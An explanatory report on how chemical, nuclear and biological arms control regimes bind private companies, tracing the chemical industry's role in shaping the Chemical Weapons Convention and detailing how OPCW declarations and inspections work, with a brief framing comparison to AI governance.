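# The private sector in arms control for dual-use technologies: chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and AI

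## How arms control regimes reach private companies

Arms control means agreements between states to restrict weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the term to agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon, from outright bans to limits on numbers and rules of conduct in war. Only governments are parties to these agreements, but companies make, own and sell much of what a chemical, nuclear or biological weapons programme would need. The governments behind each regime (the treaties, organisations, export rules and norms that together govern one kind of weapon) have therefore had to find ways to reach companies.

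The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where private companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Sceptics of AI arms control, whose case CNAS summarises, argue that a general-purpose technology with civilian origins will be exceptionally hard to control. Chemistry and biology also have civilian origins, and governments have been trying to restrain their weapons uses for about a century, with companies involved in only some of those efforts.

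### Dual-use technology

Dual-use technology means materials, equipment or knowledge with both peaceful and weapons uses, though official definitions differ in some details. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, contrasts the European Union's definition, which covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, with one from the US National Academy of Sciences, which depends on whether people use a technology for human betterment or misuse it for bioterrorism. The difference matters to companies because they can check a product against a list of items, but to guard against misuse they have to know something about their customers.

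Armies used phosgene as a choking gas in the First World War, and manufacturers today make it in bulk as an ingredient of polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. No government could ban it without closing part of its plastics industry. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty therefore sorted chemicals into lists. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the criteria as toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial utility.

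The standard example of dual-use nuclear technology is enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to the few per cent needed for power station fuel or to the much higher levels needed for a bomb. Companies own some of this technology. In a chapter of the volume that Harris edited, James Acton writes that General Electric acquired the rights to a laser enrichment process in 2006, and that few people even within the nuclear industry took much notice.

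A fermentation tank that a drug company uses to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the same volume, Harris counted more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment that one group of exporting states already controlled because they could be used in weapons. Most of them also have ordinary uses in research, medicine or agriculture.

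### Three treaties and their inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets different duties for two classes of state. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may not transfer nuclear weapons or help others build them, and all other parties may not make or acquire them (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna applies safeguards, which Madden (2026), an evaluator at the agency, describes in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts peaceful nuclear material to weapons. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens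 with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). When the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, finds that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, it must report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, sets the same rules for every party. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, each party agrees not to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has. The OPCW checks the destruction and the peaceful chemical industry. Most of its visits to companies are routine inspections, which imply no accusation. A state that suspects another of breaking the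 convention can request a challenge inspection, a surprise visit to any place on the other's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse, though managed access rules let a site shield sensitive items from view.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older and much shorter, with 15 articles. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and never to help anyone else get them. No international body checks whether they comply, and the convention's small support unit has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request.

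Under all three treaties the accused party is a state, and other states decide what follows. Iran's case shows how much discretion those states have, including over timing. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The Board's duty to report such a finding to the Security Council looks automatic on paper, but it delayed the report to give Iran time to choose a different path, as the UK government (2026) later explained. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September 2026 that inspectors had not had access to the damaged sites since. Fifteen months after its finding, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026).

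### From treaty to company

An arms control treaty binds the states that join it. Each state then passes a law that turns its treaty duties into duties for people and companies on its territory. A company that breaks that law answers to its own government in that country's courts, while the government answers to the other parties to the treaty. An inspector from The Hague, for example, has authority over a chemical firm in Mumbai only through the Indian state.

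The chemical convention is the most explicit about how its rules reach companies. Each party must enforce the ban on "persons (natural or legal)" within its jurisdiction, which includes companies. It must also appoint a National Authority, an office that liaises with other states and with the OPCW, the body in The Hague that implements the convention. According to an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must require companies to give this office the information the state needs for its declarations, which are formal reports to the OPCW on relevant facilities and activities. The OPCW also sends inspectors to companies through their national governments.

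India's implementing law is typical. Under its statement of reasons (available on Indian Kanoon), anyone engaged in activities relevant to the convention would have to register. The National Authority would collect data, check that declarations are accurate and complete, negotiate inspection agreements for particular facilities, coordinate OPCW visits and protect confidential information. A company manager in India would deal with this office far more often than with anyone from the OPCW.

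Nuclear safeguards also place obligations on the state rather than the plant operator. Each state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT concludes an agreement with the IAEA, based on a model that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use and sets up a national system to account for it. The IAEA checks the system's findings against its own measurements. The state must make sure that inspectors can do their work. Under the model, the state may object to a particular inspector, but the firm whose plant would be inspected has no such right.

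The model agreement gives commercial interests some protection. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must guard industrial secrets. If the state asks, the agency must be prepared to study especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises, without taking copies to Vienna. It must also reimburse the state or "persons under its jurisdiction" for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific agency request, provided it agreed to do so beforehand. However, the government, rather than the company, has to invoke these protections. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council without proof that material has gone into a weapon. It can do so if the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. A company that keeps poor records can therefore create an international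 problem for its government even if no one has built a weapon.

A treaty also reaches companies only as far as its obligations extend. The NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, so it does not by itself require inspections at an American enrichment plant. The five recognised nuclear powers have all voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to the IAEA.

The Biological Weapons Convention reaches companies only through national governments. Article IV requires every party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, including in companies. Many states also regulate dangerous pathogens. Harris cites the American rules on access to listed agents and a British anti-terrorism act that controls the facilities holding such agents. A biotechnology company may therefore face strict national inspections, but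 no counterpart of the OPCW receives declarations about its laboratories or visits them to check that the declarations are accurate.

Arms control obligations can also come from the UN Security Council. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members, including those that never joined the relevant conventions, to pass laws that keep materials, equipment and information for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Whether the resolution reaches a given company depends on the laws the company's government passes and how seriously officials enforce them.

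### Controls at the border

Trade needs separate rules because a buyer in one country can assemble a weapons programme from lawful purchases in several others. The NPT bars its parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. Such treaty language does not specify which valves, pumps and machine tools are covered, so groups of exporting states have drawn up lists.

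The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates its members' controls on nuclear material, reactors, enrichment equipment and related dual-use goods. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemicals, pathogens, toxins and production equipment that could serve a chemical or biological weapons programme. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods. Harris notes that these goods include items related to intrusion software and network surveillance systems.

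These three groups are export control regimes that are not based on treaties. Members agree on common lists and apply them through their own licensing laws. A company therefore applies for a license from its own country's trade or commerce ministry, which may refuse, rather than from a body such as the Australia Group. A government that is slow to control a listed item breaks a political commitment but not a treaty, so governments are less strictly bound than in the chemical or nuclear case, although national law is just as binding on exporters.

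### Four roles for a company

Companies meet these regimes in four roles, and one company can hold several of them at once.

A company's most visible role in arms control is as an inspected party. It keeps records, supplies the data behind its government's declarations and lets inspectors in. This takes staff time and can expose confidential business information, such as a process temperature, a customer list or the layout of a new production line. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention addressed this concern with an annex on confidentiality. CNAS describes a similar problem between states, where openness that would reassure a rival may also reveal a military weakness.

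A licensed exporter deals with officials before a sale, often only on paper. It has to work out whether its product is on a control list, find out who the buyer is and what the buyer intends to do with the product (know-your-customer checks), and wait for permission. No foreign inspector needs to visit its factory. Licensing burdens the company's sales and sometimes prevents them.

Companies can also advise the people who negotiate the rules, either directly or through their own government. In nuclear policy, according to Harris, governments generally address commercial interests in their internal deliberations, so outsiders see little of this process. Companies may also advise against a proposal. Harris records that the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed on-site inspections during the failed effort to add a compliance protocol to the BWC.

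Companies can help apply existing arms control rules without having a say in writing them. The IAEA now works closely with reactor designers on what it calls safeguards by design, which means planning for cameras, seals and measurements while a plant is still being designed. Madden argues that this spares companies costly refitting and makes the inspectors' work easier. The agency's symposium in November 2026 had an evening for industry exhibitors and a training day for engineers. All of this gives companies some influence over how inspections work in their plants, but not over whether inspections happen or what inspectors may demand.

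Finally, companies can regulate themselves by setting and applying standards that the law does not require. Harris reports that exporters of nuclear power plants and two associations of synthetic biology firms have committed themselves to screening customers' orders. Governments may still provide guidance. The United States, for example, issued voluntary guidelines on screening orders for gene sequences.

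These roles describe what companies did in the later cases more precisely than the phrase "limited involvement", which can mean little voice, little inspection, or both. The operator of an enrichment plant may have had IAEA cameras and seals on site for decades without being consulted about the treaty that put them there. A biotechnology firm may have had a trade association arguing its case in Washington, although no international inspector has ever had the right to visit its laboratories. A small supplier of laboratory equipment may have been neither consulted nor inspected, and may encounter arms control only when it fills in a licence form.

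## How the chemical industry helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention

American chemical companies at first opposed chemical arms control. Some of them had made poison gas during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. In 1997 the industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would let foreign inspectors into its members' plants.

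*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, traces the industry's support for a ban to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned most of the country's chemical production capacity, began to support negotiations for a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also wanted to help shape a treaty rather than be handed a bad one when it was too late to object.

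### The negotiations in Geneva

Supporting a ban in principle was easy for the companies while a treaty was a distant prospect. Governments had been discussing one in Geneva since the early 1970s, in the forum now called the Conference on Disarmament, with about 40 taking part directly. One technical problem, according to *The Australia Group at 40* in Pearls and Irritations, was how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those in ordinary industrial use. A state can make chemical weapons with commercial equipment, and satellite images do not show what is in a plant's pipes, so verifying a ban would mean sending inspectors into private plants.

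The United States proposed mandatory challenge inspections in 1984. The Soviet Union objected that they were too intrusive and would interfere with peaceful economic activity, but its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987. On 12 October, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) formally announced its support for the treaty. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) attributes the timing of this announcement to rapid progress in the talks since 1986, which had suddenly made a convention achievable.

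The chemical industry had more influence over how the treaty would work inside a chemical plant than over whether there would be a treaty. Companies committed themselves when the main diplomatic obstacle was already weakening. In *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) concludes that political change in the Soviet Union was the critical influence on the outcome.

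The CMA's 1987 statement was also guarded. It urged the US government to press for protection of confidential business information, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry and said that a foolproof system of routine checks was not feasible. European and Japanese associations took similar positions, and most offered technical advice. Their members expected extra paperwork and feared for their trade secrets, since inspection teams might include nationals of countries with competing firms.

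Senior executives from ten large American companies formed a working group that met regularly with US officials. From 1987, industry representatives also met with the negotiators in Geneva. In June 1989, for instance, industry associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Western Europe and Japan spent several days there, meeting with each other and with the delegations.

### Exports to Iraq and Libya

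While diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, some companies were helping to spread them. Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and it had bought ingredients and equipment from firms in Western Europe and elsewhere. Western governments responded by coordinating their export controls through the Australia Group. The Soviet Union and its allies coordinated their own controls, to a limited extent, in what became known as the Leipzig Group.

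A second scandal broke around the start of 1989. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a plant at Rabta that the United States identified as a chemical weapons factory. The affair prompted the West German government to tighten its foreign trade law. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Conference on Chemical Warfare* (2018), published by The Trench, trace the reform from the cabinet's first proposals in February 1989, through opposition in a parliamentary economics committee, to a final draft in May 1990.

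These cases gave the rest of the industry a strong reason to want clear rules. A company could give up military work, as the large American ones had done, and still come under suspicion because of what a competitor or customer had done with ordinary chemicals. Export controls alone were a weak remedy. Bernauer notes that members of the Australia Group differed over which substances to control and how to enforce the rules, and that more countries outside the group were building modern chemical industries. Many developing countries also saw the controls as discriminatory, because they restricted trade in civilian technology while some states kept their chemical weapons.

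### The Canberra conference

That resentment nearly spoiled the first attempt to bring governments and the whole industry together. In March 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, announced that Australia would host a conference of governments and chemical companies about trade in the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Several states saw no need for it, and some might have boycotted a meeting about export controls. So in June the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, changed its purpose to supporting the Geneva negotiations. In August the Group of 21, a bloc of mainly non-aligned countries in those talks, still warned against using the conference to promote trade restrictions.

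The Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons met in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. Hawke (1989), the Australian prime minister, put the number of governments present at 65 a few days afterwards, while Bernauer gives 66 and the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* gives 70. There were about 400 delegates, and those from industry represented about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Iran, Iraq and European industries with links to the Libyan programme joined the industry agreement reached there. Libya and Syria stayed away.

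In a joint statement, the industry representatives promised to work with governments for a global ban and to add momentum to the talks in Geneva. Australia's chief industry delegate, Tom Reynolds, told the Los Angeles Times that the global chemical industry had never before made a statement on anything. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had negotiated privately for months to reach agreement. The last difficulty was developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies. The final statement called for a convention that "protects the free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals", which suited both those countries and the companies that sold to them.

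The associations also said they would set up a permanent forum in Geneva to advise the negotiators, replacing informal arrangements. Several, including those of West Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Switzerland and Japan, said they had introduced or would soon introduce self-monitoring. Under the CMA's scheme, 175 American firms would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive exports and report suspicious orders to the government. A hotline would link the firms and the government. All these measures were voluntary, so a firm willing to supply a weapons programme could ignore them.

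Hawke (1989), in *Speech at Opening Dinner Government/Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, Canberra*, said that no entire major industry had previously been called on to take part in disarmament. Earlier agreements had given diplomats little reason to involve a whole industry. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, let Soviet inspectors into two American plants run by private contractors. By comparison, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, about a third of world capacity.

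The industry that helped to write the convention was mainly the established chemical industry of rich countries. Bernauer expected the Geneva forum to involve companies from around the world, but the Office of Technology Assessment's list of participants includes associations only from the United States, Western Europe, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. It includes none from India or Brazil, although both had growing chemical industries.

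### Trial inspections

Governments began holding trial inspections because diplomats and company experts could argue for years about what an inspector needed to see. Australia was among the first, and the archive CBW Events lists an Australian report from June 1986 on a trial inspection in the chemical industry. By the summer of 1992, at least seven governments had reported a total of ten or more trial inspections to the negotiators. France and Switzerland had each completed a second one, and Egypt's appears among the Conference on Disarmament papers from around the start of 1990.

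The trials covered both military sites and chemical plants. In August 1989 West Germany staged a challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot, where inspectors combined an expert assessment of indirect signs with random on-site checks. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concludes that this approach could dispel a suspicion of illegal weapons with a fairly high degree of certainty, without disclosing sensitive information. The result is encouraging for military sites but is less informative about chemical plants, where the production process itself may be secret. The German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) describes a trial in that harder setting.

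As the treaty expanded to cover ordinary industry, later trials did too. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists an Australian trial at a site making or handling common commercial chemicals, a Spanish challenge inspection, and an Austrian exercise in identifying "capable facilities", plants that could make weapons chemicals even if they never had. The committee also had a working group on verification in the chemical industry, with an Australian chairman and a Japanese deputy.

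The CMA carried out seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities and also practised the record-keeping. According to a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), these trials were meant to test the safeguards against industrial espionage and unreasonable searches. The association reported that the safeguards worked and that the burden was modest. But it was lobbying for ratification by then, so its verdict carries less weight than an outside evaluator's would.

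The trials informed the work on confidentiality, though it is difficult to match a particular clause of the convention to a particular trial. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) used the national trials to look for ways to prevent leaks, and thought they offered a great deal of useful information for improving the draft convention. He argued that a general principle, such as limiting inspectors to what they needed to know, would achieve little without specific procedures to support it.

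### What industry changed in the text

Companies had their clearest influence on the inspection procedures. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the Geneva forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect proprietary information, and says industry experts helped shape the rules for visiting commercial plants. The final text gives companies advance notice of routine inspections, limits how long those inspections can last, and lets governments negotiate agreements on how inspectors will work at a particular site. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group, said the companies had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

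In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, in any country. Less than four years earlier, the CMA had opposed any expansion of the checks on industry. The draft regime had concentrated on plants that produced specific dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Covering more plants would spread the burden over more countries and leave any one plant with only a small chance of a visit. It would also make it riskier for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The companies made their proposal on the condition that the inspection procedures protect their legitimate business interests.

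The negotiators widened the regime considerably, but less than the industry had suggested, because some governments resisted. The US government at first favoured the proposal, but later pressed for a narrower definition because it was concerned that routine inspections would reach sensitive military sites that made or stored the listed chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries. American negotiators often cited the companies' trade secrets as a reason for caution, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem in the talks.

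### Predictable rules and trade limits

Hawke made the commercial case for a treaty to the delegates in Canberra. He argued that without one, honest traders would be more likely to face discrimination and irrational fear of chemical technology. Credible verification, he said, would let them manufacture and trade with confidence for any legitimate civilian purpose.

American companies had a more specific interest in export rules. They already worked under strict national controls, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected that aligning these with the convention might eventually make it easier to sell to other member countries, which it called a strong incentive for the industry to support the treaty. By 1997 the CMA was instead stressing, in a second White House fact sheet titled *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, that the convention would not override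 American export law and would bring other countries up to the same standard. The two arguments are compatible, since an American exporter would gain from either looser rules at home or tighter rules for its foreign competitors.

The convention also limits trade with countries that have not joined it, depending on which of its three lists, or schedules, a chemical is on. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their direct ingredients, which have little or no commercial use, and members may transfer these only to one another. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, which members could trade with non-members only for the first three years after the treaty took effect. Schedule 3 covers chemicals with wide commercial uses, and members may export these to non-members only with a certificate that they will not go into weapons. The treaty allowed for stricter controls on Schedule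 3 exports after five years.

American negotiators had insisted on such penalties to pressure states that refused to join. If the Senate rejected the treaty, American companies would face them too. A company that disliked inspections could no longer assume that rejection would leave its business unaffected.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year was at stake. Sources differ on what this figure measured. One White House fact sheet refers to two-way trade and the other to sales, while Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports up to $600 million in annual exports. By any of these measures the sum was small for the industry as a whole, since $600 million was about 0.2 per cent of the $292 billion in American chemical shipments in 1991. The loss could still have been serious for a company that specialised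 in a Schedule 2 chemical, particularly if its overseas customers switched permanently to a European supplier.

### The Senate fight of 1997

The United States signed the convention in January 1993. Enough other countries later ratified it for it to take effect on 29 April 1997, but the Senate had still not approved it. In March 1997, the CMA's president complained that every senator he visited was surprised to learn that the chemical industry supported the treaty. Two weeks before the convention was due to take effect, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by the treaty's leading opponent, Jesse Helms, held a hearing on how the treaty would affect American business.

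The association's Fred Webber testified that his members had at first shared many of the critics' worries. He said they had helped to develop the inspection and record-keeping rules, tested them repeatedly and concluded that the treaty did not threaten American business. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 260 members, most of them small companies, also supported ratification. The trade associations of the drug and biotechnology industries supported it too, although both industries opposed on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

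Helms disputed the CMA's right to speak for business. He said it represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000, many of which had never heard of it. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that large firms could cope with regulation much better than small ones, so regulation served as a barrier to new competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment had found in 1993 that the reporting rules would add only slightly to large firms' paperwork but would be a proportionately greater burden on small ones.

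Most of the companies affected would nevertheless have little to do. The White House expected the treaty to reach about 2,000 companies, of which some 1,800 would only have to complete a short form about the range of chemicals they produced. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, said that 11 American facilities would come under the rules for Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under those for Schedule 2 and about 100 under those for Schedule 3. His figures were close to the administration's estimate that about 140 companies were likely to face routine inspection. Oil refineries, explosives makers and producers of polymers, the raw material of plastics, were exempt. The CMA represented a minority of the companies with obligations under the treaty, but its members made up a large proportion of those likely to face routine inspection.

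The risk to trade secrets was real, but the critics exaggerated it. Helms warned of Iranian and Chinese inspectors demanding to go through a company's records. The Office of Technology Assessment, which was not promoting the treaty, had already found that companies could manage the risk by preparing well, for example by covering sensitive equipment. It also found that inspections might add only marginally to the threat, given the many other ways to steal industrial secrets. The record of nuclear inspections was also reassuring. According to Greco, by 1991 there had been few allegations of misconduct by IAEA staff over confidential information, and none was very significant.

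The critics had a stronger argument about searches. Helms objected that if a company refused a challenge inspection, the Clinton administration would not require a criminal search warrant, which depends on evidence of a probable crime. Biden replied that every search would need a warrant, but he allowed for either a criminal warrant or an administrative one, which is easier to get. The question was still open because Congress had not yet passed the law that would apply the treaty to American companies. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned four years earlier that companies might sue to keep inspectors out unless that law settled the constitutional issues.

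The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. It attached 28 conditions, including one on searches that the critics had asked for. If a company refused an inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection but only an administrative warrant for a routine one.

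## How the OPCW inspects chemical companies

OPCW inspectors have been visiting chemical plants since 1997 under rules that companies helped to shape. They made 200 such inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A government office and the company's own staff do much of the work, and most companies that report in a given year are not inspected that year.

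### Which plants report and which can expect a visit

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, from the most dangerous to the most commercially useful. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but also to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene.

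Another category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any of the lists. According to the American regulations reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, governments declare them to identify plants that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients.

Governments must declare a plant site to the OPCW if it exceeds a set threshold for Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, but the site can receive a routine inspection only if it exceeds a higher one. Every declared Schedule 1 facility is open to inspection. For unlisted organic chemicals taken together, the declaration and inspection thresholds are the same, although plants making certain kinds must be declared at a lower level. The figures below come from the convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Annex on Implementation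 and Verification*.

| Category | Declaration: more than | Routine inspection: more than |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (research, medical or pharmaceutical production) | 100 grams a year | every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: weapons ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
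| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals, all together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| An unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 limits apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemicals, while the limits for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals apply only to production. Unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because these elements are common in chemical weapons. For example, sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur.

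The inspection threshold for Schedule 3 applies to a site's combined production of those chemicals, excluding any that it makes in amounts of 30 tonnes or less. A site making 120 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and 100 tonnes of another can therefore be inspected. A site making 190 tonnes of one and 20 tonnes of another is declared but cannot be routinely inspected, because the 20 tonnes are excluded from the total.

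### Declarations through a National Authority

In Britain, companies report to a National Authority within the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). It collects information from about 350 organisations a year, including universities, according to DESNZ's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires these organisations to supply the data and admit OPCW inspectors.

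Britain's declarations to the OPCW do not list most of these organisations individually. In 2025, 253 of them contributed to national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which cover quantities too small for a site declaration. Britain sets no minimum for these totals, so a trader that imports a single drum of a listed chemical has to report it. Only 76 declarations that year were for particular sites: 66 for unlisted organic chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3.

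Governments file declarations twice a year. They must report the past year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. They must also forecast the coming year's activity, at least 60 days before the year begins for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and at least 90 days before for Schedule 1 chemicals. Plants making unlisted organic chemicals need to report only past production.

### A phosgene plant from declaration to departure

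Suppose a British company makes 500 tonnes of phosgene a year and uses it to produce polycarbonate plastic in the building next door. It expects to make the same amount in 2027. Its output is above both Schedule 3 thresholds, so Britain must declare the site and the OPCW may inspect it.

The company enters its forecast in the National Authority's online database, and Britain sends it to The Hague by early November 2026. The declaration gives the site's name, owner and address, and the purpose of production. Schedule 3 declarations give tonnage only in broad bands, and this plant's band, 200 to 1,000 tonnes, would tell a competitor little. By the end of March 2027, Britain also has to declare what the plant actually made in 2026.

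OPCW staff use software to choose which Schedule 3 sites to inspect at random. They weight the draw to spread inspections fairly across regions and to account for what they know about each site, its chemicals and its activities. No site can receive more than two of these inspections in a year.

If the phosgene plant is selected for inspection in June 2027, the OPCW must notify the British government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site. The National Authority alerts the company, which then has about five days to find its records, prepare a safety briefing and decide what it doesn't want the inspectors to see. A Schedule 2 plant might get only 48 hours' notice.

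British officials accompany the inspectors. When the team arrives, company staff have up to three hours to explain the site's layout, the work done there and the safety rules. The inspection may then last up to 24 hours unless the government agrees to an extension. The limit for a Schedule 2 plant is 96 hours.

The inspectors check that the site's activities match the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. At the phosgene plant, they might follow the process from the supply of chlorine and carbon monoxide to the pipe that carries the gas next door, and compare the size of the equipment with the declared output. They can interview staff in the presence of a government representative, and they can look at records if they and the government agree that this would help. If they want photographs or samples, company or government staff normally take them while the inspectors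 watch.

Some inspections include sampling to check for listed chemicals that the company has not declared. Britain received three inspections at organic chemical plants in 2025, only one of which included sampling and analysis.

After the inspection, the team goes over its preliminary findings with company staff and government officials and leaves a written copy, along with a list of any samples and documents it is taking. A government representative countersigns to confirm having seen the findings, which does not imply agreement. This meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. The inspectors then leave, about a week after the company first heard they were coming.

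The inspectors have ten days to write a factual final report, which goes to the British government for comment. The report and any comments must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. According to The Trench, the Director-General may then ask the government for clarification, and otherwise sends a letter that closes the inspection.

### Protecting trade secrets

At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors concentrate on the declared plant, but the phosgene company's most valuable secrets may be in the plastics building. If inspectors need to see another part of the site to clear up an ambiguity, they have to agree with the government on how much access they will have. The company might propose that they follow the phosgene pipe as far as the reactor, with a cover over the panel that displays the reactor's temperature and pressure.

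The convention sets out its managed access rules most fully for challenge inspections, and governments may also apply them at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the results do not reveal a recipe. At a large site, the government can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings to enter instead of searching them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one member of the team to a sensitive area.

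In a challenge inspection, a government that limits access in these ways must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. For instance, if they cannot enter a room, it might show them delivery records or let them take a sample from the drain outside. Without this duty, a state could hide evidence of a violation by claiming to protect trade secrets.

As with nuclear safeguards, the government holds most of these rights, and the company depends on officials to use them. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a guide from India's National Authority for the officials who escort inspectors, says their duties include protecting the facility's confidential information and clearing up any doubts the inspectors have. These duties can conflict, because explaining enough to avoid an ambiguity in the report could expose the company's process.

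Other rules protect the information after it leaves the site. In Britain, companies choose a confidentiality level for the data in their declarations, and information from an inspection may receive a higher one. The convention restricts access within the OPCW to people who need the information for their work. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. The inspectors' final report is confidential and may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

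### How often inspectors come

Of the 200 inspections in 2025, 130 were at other chemical production facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. A few of these sites do not belong to companies. Britain's only declared Schedule 1 facility, for example, is part of the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urged a return to that level. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

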